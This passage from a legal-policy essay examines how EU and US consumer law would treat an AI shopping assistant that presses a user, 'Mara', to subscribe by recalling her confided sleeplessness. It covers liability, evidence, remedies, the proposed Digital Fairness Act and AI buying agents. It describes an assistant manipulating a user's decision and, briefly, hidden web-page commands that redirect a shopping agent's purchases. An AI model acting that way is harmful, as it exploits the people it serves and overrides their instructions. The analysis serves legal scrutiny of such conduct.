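BEUC's recommendation contains no replacement wording, which would be difficult to write. Defining consumers merely as people who can be tired, hurried or biased would add little to *Compass Banca*. Defining them as unable to resist personalised selling might force a court to treat almost any tailored recommendation, including useful ones, as unfair.

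A new definition would also leave part of the problem unsolved. It could lower the care that the law expects of the average consumer, but that consumer still wouldn't have Mara's troubles. Someone who sleeps well will probably ignore a promise of better sleep, however tired or inattentive the law assumes them to be. In the example with 100,000 users, the claim would still mislead 2% of all users and 40% of the poor sleepers.

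Busch and colleagues would clarify the standard but see no need to revise it fundamentally, because *Compass Banca* shows that courts can already take account of biases and circumstances. They suggest writing the recent case law into the recitals and considering digital vulnerability when applying the average consumer test. They would also write into the law a flexible understanding of vulnerability that includes temporary circumstances, alongside protection for groups such as children. CERRE's report received support or input from companies including Apple, Temu and TikTok, though its authors say the views are their own.

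A recital could help in a court that still assumes a perfectly rational shopper, but the authority would have to prove that a bias mattered. They also recommend a ban on personalised advertising that exploits a consumer's specific vulnerabilities, including temporary ones, which would do more for Mara. An authority applying the ban would look at what the retailer exploited, and the average consumer would matter much less.

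*Digital fairness* (2025), by the digital industry trade association DIGITALEUROPE, argues against changing the definition because doing so would create vague standards and upset settled principles. It says the EU has enough rules but enforces them unevenly, so authorities need more money, staff and technical tools, and guidance that draws on behavioural research. *Digital Regulation*, by the law firm Osborne Clarke, makes a similar point about legal certainty. It considers the concepts of the average consumer, the average member of a group and the vulnerable consumer flexible enough to fit different contexts.

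The industry has a good point about enforcement. The Commission's Fitness Check found that authorities enforced consumer law too little, and a new definition wouldn't give them more staff. But DIGITALEUROPE overstates what existing law covers. It cites the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities as proof that manipulative techniques are already unlawful, without mentioning that the ban requires significant harm. Mara's 40 euros a month would probably not meet that threshold. The flexibility that Osborne Clarke describes would help her only if a court defined the targeted group narrowly.

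The European Commission seems to have been cautious about the main benchmark, since its proposal keeps the substance of the general clause and the changes to Article 5(3) would affect only vulnerable groups.

### A benchmark fitted to what the trader knew

A court could also keep the ordinary standard of care but give the imagined consumer the troubles that the trader knew about. It would ask how a reasonably careful person would react to the message if they had told the retailer what Mara did. If Mara's neighbour sleeps just as badly but has never told the assistant, and receives a general advertisement for the subscription, the court would judge that advertisement by how the average consumer would react. The difference seems fair, because the retailer couldn't have exploited a trouble it didn't know about.

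The law already contains parts of this approach. The rule on undue influence covers a trader who uses a misfortune it knows about, and Article 5(3) depends on what the trader could foresee. A benchmark based on knowledge would also answer the objections about privacy and predictability fairly well, because the retailer wouldn't have to collect anything new and could check its own records.

A company's knowledge is harder to establish when only its software has read the conversation. If the law counted only what employees knew or what a customer's profile recorded, such as the label "tired", a retailer could avoid responsibility by not reading conversations or creating such labels. Its system, if trained to increase sales, might still learn to push harder when someone types short, anxious messages at night. The benchmark would work only if the law treated the trader as knowing whatever its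 system used to choose the words, even if nobody had written it down.

The retailer would still have some incentive not to know things about its customers, but that isn't always bad. If it deleted its chat records every evening to avoid responsibility, the assistant couldn't bring up what Mara had confided three weeks earlier.

### What "reasonable certainty" would do

The proposed DFA uses a stricter test of knowledge. Article 12 would limit advertising to minors, and Article 13 would limit personalised prices for minors and vulnerable adults. Both limits depend on what the trader knows "with reasonable certainty". According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, both rules are narrower than the headlines suggest, because of this threshold and because traders wouldn't have to process more data to reach that certainty.

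Suppose the retailer charges the 14,000 customers flagged as vulnerable 50 euros a month instead of 40. The 4,500 who really are vulnerable would together pay an extra 45,000 euros a month. Yet the threshold would probably keep Article 13 from applying to any of them, because the retailer would know only that each flagged customer had a 32% chance of being vulnerable, which is far from certainty.

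A more accurate system might not change the result. If it recognised 99% of vulnerable customers and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others, about 84% of the flagged customers would be vulnerable. "Reasonable certainty" isn't defined as a percentage, so a court could decide either way. A foreseeability test would be much easier to meet, because the retailer could foresee that thousands of the flagged customers were vulnerable even if it couldn't say which ones. Sellers that work with probabilities can profit from knowing about a group, but the threshold in Article 13 depends on what they know about each person.

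A high threshold makes sense because, if a 32% chance were enough, cautious traders might check everyone's age, health and finances before offering a discount. The proposal leaves age checks to the EU KIDS Act, which is also still a proposal.

Chat records could make it easier to prove reasonable certainty that a customer is a minor than it is with ordinary advertising. Suppose a customer tells a retailer's assistant that she has a maths test tomorrow, that she is in year ten, and that her mother mustn't see the bill. Any adult reading this would be reasonably certain that she was a minor. The retailer might say that nobody read it and that it had no duty to process more data. An authority could answer that the assistant had already processed those words to reply.

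Mara also spoke plainly, but Article 13 doesn't help her because she paid the same price as everyone else. Her case would be much stronger if the retailer had charged her 50 euros because her messages sounded desperate. Even then, an authority would have to show that her troubles made her legally vulnerable and that the pricing was reasonably likely to cause harm.

The certainty threshold doesn't apply to Article 12's separate ban on advertising that uses sensitive data, such as health data. An authority would have to establish which data the retailer used, but not what the retailer knew about Mara's vulnerability. This rule extends a ban in the Digital Services Act from online platforms to other traders, as Busch and colleagues had recommended.

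### Duties on design

Lawmakers could avoid much of the argument about perspective by regulating how companies build their systems. A policy brief from the DSA Observatory (2026), a research project at the University of Amsterdam, proposes a standard of "digital professional diligence", which a company would breach by exploiting digital vulnerability, or the imbalance of power between itself and its users. BEUC wants professional diligence to require fairness "by design and by default", possibly including behavioural tests to make sure interfaces don't mislead people.

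Such tests could deal with the arithmetic problem if companies had to report more than an average. Suppose the retailer tests its claim about feeling better within a week and finds that it misleads 2% of users, which looks harmless. If the retailer also had to report the result for every group that its assistant treats differently, it would find before release that the claim misleads 40% of poor sleepers. It couldn't test every possible group, but it could test the ones its assistant uses to tailor sales messages.

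Critics doubt that a general duty of fairness would be clear enough to enforce. DIGITALEUROPE includes such a duty among the vague standards it opposes. Busch and colleagues question how authorities would enforce a separate duty to make "best efforts", and whether it would add much. They prefer a principle of interpretation, under which courts would consider a trader's design choices when deciding whether the trader had shown professional diligence. They also want to avoid excessive burdens on small firms.

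Redefining professional diligence would not be enough, because the general clause also requires a likely effect on consumers' behaviour. The retailer could admit that its assistant was badly designed and still argue that most people would have ignored the reminder.

The legislature could remove this defence by adding a specific duty to the proposed DFA's new digital rules, because breaching those rules would be unfair in itself. The duty might prohibit sellers from using a customer's confidences to overcome a refusal. An authority would then have to prove what the assistant did, but not how a typical poor sleeper would have reacted. The duty would need careful wording, because an assistant can also use a confidence to the customer's benefit. For example, if Mara had said that money was tight, the assistant might remind her of this before she spent 40 euros a month.

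## Who is responsible, what can be proved and what consumers can recover

A ban on using what customers confide to overcome a refusal would do little for Mara unless somebody could show who broke it and make them pay. Under the UCPD, one message is enough for a breach, and nobody has to prove intent. Difficulties arise when several companies contributed to the message, or when Mara asks for her money back.

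### The retailer, the supplier and the model developer

The retailer is the obvious defendant. It uses the assistant to sell, so the assistant's messages count as the retailer's own, as the Canadian tribunal held in Air Canada's case. According to *Retail & Consumer*, a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird, the autonomy of AI agents leaves some liability questions open, but the law will probably treat an AI adviser as an extension of the business that uses it.

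Britain's CMA took the same view in March 2026. KPMG reports that, under its guidance, consumer law applies whether customers deal with employees or AI agents, even if another company supplied the agent. The guidance has no statutory force, but Davey and Derkacz, of the law firm Cripps, conclude that the CMA won't accept an agent's autonomy or technical complexity as mitigation.

The supplier is harder to hold liable. The UCPD covers anyone who acts on behalf of a trader, and the retailer was arguably acting for the supplier as well as for itself when it took money to recommend the subscription. The supplier would answer that it paid for a recommendation and never saw its wording. That answer would fail if the supplier had provided the claim about feeling better within a week.

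The proposed DFA addresses a similar problem in influencer marketing. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 11(6) would require brands to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that the influencers they use comply. The proposal defines influencers by their popularity with an audience, a definition that hardly fits a shop's AI assistant. But the legislature could easily place the same duty on companies that pay for AI recommendations.

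The company that built the underlying model sold it to the retailer and had no dealings with Mara. The UCPD doesn't cover sales between businesses, and an authority would struggle to show that the developer was promoting a sleep subscription. A large retailer can demand tests and compensation from the developer in their contract, but a small shop has little bargaining power and may end up paying for behaviour it can't inspect or change. Still, it makes sense for Mara's claim to start with the retailer, because she can't be expected to find out who built the model.

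### Persuasion that nobody chose

The assistant's pressure on Mara may not result from any one company's decision. The retailer may have told the assistant only to be helpful, and the developer may have trained the model on ratings from people who liked warm, confident answers. Each company could then truthfully deny having chosen to remind Mara of her bad nights.

This is no defence to a breach of the UCPD or Section 5, but it can affect what consumers recover. In Germany, consumers can claim damages for an unfair practice only if the trader acted intentionally or negligently. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management* (2021) that the FTC can't go straight to a federal court for refunds under the provision it had long used. To get refunds for a breach of Section 5 alone, the agency must first win an administrative case and then show that a reasonable person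 would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

A claimant's best response is to look for carelessness in the decisions that people did make, such as releasing the model without testing how it responds when consumers hesitate. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took care, or that something else caused the loss.

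### Influence with nothing to sell

A free, general-purpose chatbot might persuade a man to cut off contact with his family without anyone earning anything from his decision. The chatbot's provider may well be a trader, and false claims about the chatbot would be a commercial practice, but the advice about his family does not promote a product. A researcher who puts a model online for free may not be a trader.

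The legislature could close this gap by widening the concept of commercial practices to cover all online influence. But courts would then have to apply a standard designed for shoppers to advice about religion, politics and family life, where people disagree about what a well-informed decision is. The AI Act seems a better place for such cases because its ban on manipulation doesn't depend on a sale, although it requires significant harm. If the man suffers an injury, he may also have a claim under ordinary liability law.

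### Getting hold of the conversation

Mara has to show what the assistant wrote, but the retailer holds the record. The GDPR entitles her to a copy of her personal data, normally free and within a month, and this should include her chats. It might not include the assistant's instructions or the sales tests that shaped its behaviour, and without these she can't tell whether the reminder was an accident. The DRCF, a forum of British regulators, warns that AI agents may become "black boxes", making it hard for customers to contest decisions such as a refused refund.

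EU consumer authorities have more tools. They can demand documents and data, and make test purchases without revealing who they are. But a new test customer won't have spent three weeks confiding in the assistant, so an investigator would have to build up that history first to test how the assistant uses it.

The retailer may also have deleted the chat. EU consumer law contains no general duty to keep sales conversations, and the AI Act's logging rules apply to high-risk systems, which shopping assistants normally aren't. The law could require traders to keep any conversation that led to a purchase until the deadline for legal claims has passed. Privacy advocates could object to storing the troubles people disclosed in these chats for years. Traders could meet much of that objection by storing the conversations where the selling system can't use them.

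Replaying the conversation is less reliable than keeping a record of it. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and companies keep updating them. If an expert ran Mara's conversation 200 times and the reminder appeared in 130 of the runs, this would support her account and show that the reminder was not a rare output. If it never appeared, the retailer might have changed the model since. The expert would need the version Mara used, with the same instructions and stored memories, and the developer may already have retired it.

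### Would Mara have subscribed anyway?

An authority can stop a practice because it is likely to change the average consumer's decision, but a consumer who wants damages usually has to show that it changed their own. Mara will say that she wouldn't have subscribed without the reminder. She may be right, but she also wanted to sleep better and was already considering the offer. Once she knows that the subscription didn't help, she can hardly judge impartially what she would have done.

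The retailer's sales figures could provide better evidence than her memory. Suppose that, among similar customers who hesitate, 60 in 1,000 subscribe without a reminder of their troubles and 90 in 1,000 subscribe with one. At least 30 of those 90 would not otherwise have subscribed, but nobody can say which 30. If the true number is close to that minimum, each of the 90 has about a one in three chance of having subscribed because of the reminder. All 90 could lose in a court that requires each to show that this is more likely than not. If each pays for a full year, the retailer would keep 14,400 euros from the 30 people it influenced.

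A court could instead award each of the 90 customers 160 euros, a third of the 480 euros each paid. The retailer would then repay 14,400 euros in total. Courts don't normally calculate damages this way, and some customers would get money for a choice they would have made anyway. But the result would be more accurate than paying nobody.

British law avoids the problem in another way. Under its 2014 rules on private redress, the test is whether a misleading or aggressive practice was a "significant factor" in the consumer's decision. Mara could meet that test even if she already had other reasons to subscribe. Consumers who meet it can cancel the contract within 90 days in some cases, or claim a discount that depends on how serious the practice was.

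### Who should have to prove what

Consumer groups want the law to move part of the burden of proof to companies. DECO (2025), a Portuguese consumer organisation, asks for rules of proof suited to digital markets. It also wants specific rules for contracts made through chatbots, because consumers are too often unaware that they have made a contract.

The European Commission proposed something similar for AI in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, but it would have helped Mara very little. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had led to the AI system's output. The injured person would still have had to prove that the output caused the loss, which is the difficult part when the output is an argument and the loss follows from a decision. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after concluding that legislators were unlikely to agree on it.

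A better rule would divide the burden of proof according to who holds the evidence. If the retailer can't produce a record of the conversation, the court could accept Mara's account of it. If the record shows that the assistant used something she had confided to overcome her hesitation, the court could presume that this affected her decision. The retailer could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that she had put the subscription in her basket before the assistant mentioned her troubles.

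The retailer would rightly object that it can't establish what she was thinking any better than she can, but only the retailer can compare thousands of customers. It might also fear claims from people who just regret a purchase. EU law already lets consumers cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so for small sums the presumption would add only a modest burden.

### Refunds and collective actions in the EU

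The UCPD originally left individual compensation to national law. Article 11a, which was added in 2019 and has applied since May 2022, requires that consumers harmed by an unfair practice have access to proportionate and effective remedies, including compensation and, where relevant, a price reduction or the end of the contract. Member states can set the conditions for these remedies, which is why Germany can require fault. The same message could therefore lead to a refund in one country and no remedy in another.

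Mara may not need Article 11a if she acts quickly. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, she normally has 14 days to withdraw from a contract made online, although she may have to pay for what she has already used if she asked for the service to start at once. If the retailer never told her about her right to withdraw, she gets up to another 12 months.

The same directive requires a trader to make sure that consumers explicitly acknowledge an obligation to pay when they order. Otherwise the order doesn't bind them. If Mara only typed "ok, let's try it" and the assistant charged her card, she might owe nothing, and she wouldn't have to discuss her state of mind or the assistant's purpose.

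For people who notice too late, the main obstacle is cost, since few would pay a lawyer to recover 120 euros. The EU's directive on representative actions, which has applied since June 2023, lets approved consumer organisations sue on behalf of many people. They can seek an order to stop a practice without proving that anyone lost money or that the trader was at fault. They can also seek refunds, and a court can order the trader to disclose evidence once the organisation has presented what it could reasonably obtain. The law firm A&L Goodbody reports that class actions are increasing across the EU.

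Persuasive AI makes these actions harder. They work best when everyone has suffered the same wrong, but each of the retailer's customers had a different conversation. An organisation would need to show a common cause, such as an instruction to the AI to use customers' concerns when they hesitate. If it could prove only that some conversations were unfair, the court might have to examine them one by one, which would remove the savings from bringing the claims together.

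### What product liability leaves out

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and claimants don't have to prove fault. They can also sue the maker of a defective component, which could include the developer of the underlying model.

Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and presume that its product was defective if it refuses. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is likely. Consumer groups want similar rules for unfair selling.

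But the directive covers only death and personal injury, damage to private property, and the loss of private data. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. Purely financial loss doesn't count, so Mara couldn't use the directive to recover her 40 euros a month. She might have a claim if the assistant had persuaded her to stop taking a prescribed medicine and she had become ill.

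Even then, the developer would probably argue that a bad answer is information rather than a defective product. The directive's recitals say that information is not a product. The Court of Justice had already held, similarly, in 2021 that wrong advice did not make an Austrian newspaper defective, after a column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes.

A chatbot generates its own advice, whereas the newspaper only carried its columnist's, so dangerous advice from a chatbot may show that the software doesn't work safely. That seems the better view where a chatbot gives such advice repeatedly, but no court has yet decided the point under the new directive.

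### Private claims in the United States

Only the FTC can enforce the FTC Act, so consumers rely on state consumer protection statutes, which differ considerably. New York's, for example, lets a person injured by a deceptive practice recover their actual loss or $50, whichever is greater, and courts can award legal fees. Some statutes also let individuals sue over unfair practices, but under those that limit them to deception, a customer pressured with true statements would have no claim.

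Many companies' terms require customers to resolve disputes individually through private arbitration. The Supreme Court has generally upheld such terms, even where they rule out class actions. State attorneys general aren't parties to those contracts, so for small losses their lawsuits may help consumers more than consumers' own right to sue.

Companies that operate chatbots have a further defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. For example, it protects a shop that hosts a customer's dishonest review. It is a weak defence for text the chatbot itself generates, because a company loses the protection if it is even partly responsible for creating or developing the content.

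Some answers will mix both kinds of content. If the claim that most people feel better within a week was copied from the supplier's product page, the retailer could argue that the supplier provided it. But the assistant itself added that the claim applied to people "like her" when it spoke to Mara. The retailer would have no plausible Section 230 defence for the reminder of her bad nights, because no other company wrote it.

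### *Garcia* and free speech

The other defence is the First Amendment, which protects free speech. It was central to *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, had talked for months to chatbots on Character.ai before he killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The company argued that the chatbots' words were speech and that users had a right to receive them.

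In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights, but she wasn't prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. A claim under Florida's consumer protection statute also survived.

The ruling allowed the case to proceed but did not finally decide any of the issues. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the judge's reasoning. The case also concerned a child's death, and a judge may be less willing to put the free speech question aside when an adult complains about a subscription.

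In another ruling from the same month, a company won without either defence. ChatGPT had given a journalist an invented accusation of embezzlement against the radio host Mark Walters. A Georgia court dismissed his defamation claim, partly because OpenAI had warned users about errors and the journalist didn't believe the answer. That reasoning would be less useful to a retailer whose customer believed the assistant and paid.

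Whether a chatbot's output is speech may matter less than it seems when the chatbot is selling something. American courts give commercial speech some protection, but none if it is misleading. The retailer therefore couldn't use the First Amendment to defend a false promise of better sleep, whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

The defence is much stronger when the pressure relies on true statements. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescribing records for drug marketing. Drug companies had used those records to tailor sales pitches to individual doctors. A law against using a customer's confidences to sell to her would face a similar challenge. Its supporters could reply that the doctors were professionals listening to a salesperson, while Mara had confided in what seemed to be a helper. A narrow law against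 overcoming a customer's refusal would also be easier to justify than a broad one against personalised selling.

### AI agents that buy for consumers

AI systems can buy for consumers as well as sell to them. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026) cites a survey finding that 46% of EU consumers already use AI tools to discover products, and an estimate that AI agents could handle between 10% and 20% of online purchases by 2030.

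Articles 26 and 27 of the proposed DFA deal with software that can conclude contracts for its user without human intervention. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an article by the law firm William Fry, explains that Article 26 would apply to any trader offering such software to consumers. This includes a retailer with its own shopping assistant, but not financial services. When consumers first use the agent, they would have to choose one of three settings:

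- They confirm every contract that the agent proposes.
- They confirm only some contracts, according to their own criteria, such as a maximum price.
- They let the agent conclude contracts without confirmation.

Consumers could change the setting at any time. Dolejš reports that before asking for confirmation, the agent would always have to give basic information, including the price and the trader's identity.

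Article 26(4)(b) is stricter about conflicts of interest. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest with the seller, the agent must disclose this and ask the consumer to confirm, whatever setting the consumer chose. Legal 500 describes this as a duty of loyalty. An agent funded by its users' subscriptions could therefore buy on its own, but one that earns commissions would have to ask each time. Busch, whose research the Commission used in its impact assessment, sees the disclosure duty as a way to prevent "double agents".

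In Mara's case, the rule would require the assistant to disclose the supplier's payment before she subscribed, if the assistant could conclude the contract for her. If it only sent her to a payment page, the retailer could argue that she made the contract herself and that Article 26 didn't apply. The rule also largely doesn't regulate the conversation before the confirmation. An assistant could disclose the payment and then bring up her bad nights, or persuade her to switch to the setting without confirmations. An authority would have to challenge either tactic under the rules on manipulation and pressure.

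Article 27 would relax the duty to give information where both the buyer and the seller use automated systems. Under the recitals, consumers keep their rights even if the agent acts entirely alone.

### Whose understanding counts when software reads the offer

Consumer law assumes that the average consumer is a person and that a person reads the offer. Busch calls this law human-centric. An AI agent isn't embarrassed by a button that makes refusing sound foolish, and it can read all the terms in a second. The small print that hid Amazon Prime's renewal terms might not mislead it. Busch considers this resistance plausible but unproven.

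Sellers can mislead AI agents in ways that no person would notice. A web page can contain hidden commands, and tiny changes to a picture can make an agent misidentify it. A court that asked how the average consumer would understand such a page might find nothing wrong with it, because the version people see is clear. Before the Commission published its proposal for the DFA, Busch listed the lack of any rule protecting agents from manipulation among the most urgent gaps. Article 10 of the proposal still refers to interfaces that deceive or manipulate "consumers".

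A legal test based on the average AI agent could fail to protect some shoppers, because agents differ more sharply than people do. If a hidden command works every time on one shopping agent, and 15% of shoppers use that agent, the typical agent is still unaffected. Those shoppers did nothing careless, and the hidden command has no honest purpose for a court to weigh against their loss.

It would make more sense to focus on what the consumer told the agent to do. If Mara instructs her agent to find something for her sleep that costs at most 20 euros and has no minimum term, and a hidden command makes it buy a six-month subscription, the seller has distorted her economic behaviour through her agent. A court wouldn't need to decide what the software understood. This reading also fits the last part of Article 10, which covers material distortion of consumers' economic behaviour as well as deception.

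Who pays is less clear when the agent bought the wrong thing without anyone tricking it. According to Busch, EU consumer law gives little specific guidance on how to divide the loss between the consumer, the agent's provider and the seller. Mara instructed the agent, its provider built it, and an honest seller had no reason to doubt the order. The provider seems best placed to bear losses from malfunctions, because it can test the agent and spread the cost over all its users. Busch suggests requiring a new human confirmation for purchases above a certain value, which would limit the losses.

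American law is just as unsettled. In August 2026, a federal appeals court set aside an order that Amazon had won against Perplexity, which makes the shopping agent Comet. On the evidence before it, the court held that under the federal computer misuse law, the user who directs the agent is the one who accesses Amazon's systems. If courts applied the same reasoning to contracts, consumers could be bound by whatever their agents ordered.

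Amazon's complaint also alleged, according to Hogan Lovells, that Perplexity had placed some customers' orders through accounts that Perplexity itself managed, which could make returns difficult. CBA, a trade group for American banks, says it is uncertain how the Electronic Fund Transfer Act applies to payments by AI agents. The 1978 law limits consumers' losses from many unauthorised transfers, but it generally excludes payments by someone to whom the consumer gave the means of access. It is an open question whether software can count as "someone" under that exclusion.

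### Fines of up to 6% of turnover

The proposed DFA would change who can punish traders as well as what traders must do. National authorities currently enforce EU consumer law, even in coordinated cases. Article 30(4) would let the Commission itself investigate and act against "widespread infringements with a Union dimension", and Article 35(6) would let it fine traders up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. The Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, this is the main reason for replacing the directive with a regulation.

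National authorities would keep their own fines. In coordinated cross-border cases, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of the trader's turnover in the countries concerned, or 2 million euros where turnover figures are unavailable. S&D's *Proposal on better enforcement and modernisation of EU consumer protection rules* (2018) outlines Commission plans that already included the 4% figure alongside individual remedies.

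The two percentages can produce very different fines. If a retailer has a worldwide turnover of 2 billion euros, 500 million of it from the affected countries, the Commission could fine it up to 120 million euros. The maximum national fine would be 20 million euros if national law caps fines at 4%, the lowest cap allowed.

The Commission could take only cases with a Union dimension. Under the current cooperation rules, an infringement has a Union dimension only if it harms consumers in at least two thirds of the member states, which together have at least two thirds of the EU's population. If the new rules keep that definition, the 6% would not apply to a retailer active in only five countries.

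For private conversations, the chance of detection may matter more than the maximum fine. If emotional pressure earns the retailer an extra 15 million euros a year and carries a one in ten chance of a 120 million euro fine, the expected fine is only 12 million euros, so a company that considered only profit would continue. Doubling the chance of detection would deter it as much as doubling the fine, and would also stop more of the practice.

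### Who could act over Mara's subscription

The table applies if Mara lives in the EU and her contract is with the retailer. If the contract is with the supplier, she would have to send her withdrawal to the supplier.

| Who acts | Against whom | What they could get | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara, within 14 days | Retailer | An end to the contract and most or all of her money | Acting in time |
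| Mara, later | Retailer | A refund, damages or an end to the contract under Article 11a | Proving what the assistant wrote and that it changed her decision |
| Mara | Supplier | Possibly damages | Showing that the retailer acted on its behalf |
| Mara | Model developer | Probably nothing | The developer sold her nothing, and she has no injury |
| A consumer organisation | Retailer | An order to stop, and refunds for many customers | Finding a common cause in different conversations |
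| A national consumer authority | Retailer, perhaps the supplier | An order and, depending on national law, a fine | Discovering what happens in private chats |
| An AI Act authority | Retailer or model developer | A fine | Significant harm |
| The Commission, if the proposed DFA becomes law | Retailer | A fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Harm in enough countries |

If Mara lived in the United States, she could bring a claim against the retailer under her state's consumer statute, quite possibly in arbitration. The FTC or her state's attorney general could act against the retailer without her involvement. The false promise and the hidden payment would be much easier to pursue there than the reminder of her bad nights.

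None of the fines would go to Mara. Her best chance of getting her money back is to withdraw within 14 days, because nobody then has to decide whether the assistant manipulated her. She should ask for a copy of the chat at the same time and send it to a consumer organisation or the national authority, since it could be the first evidence anyone outside the company has seen.
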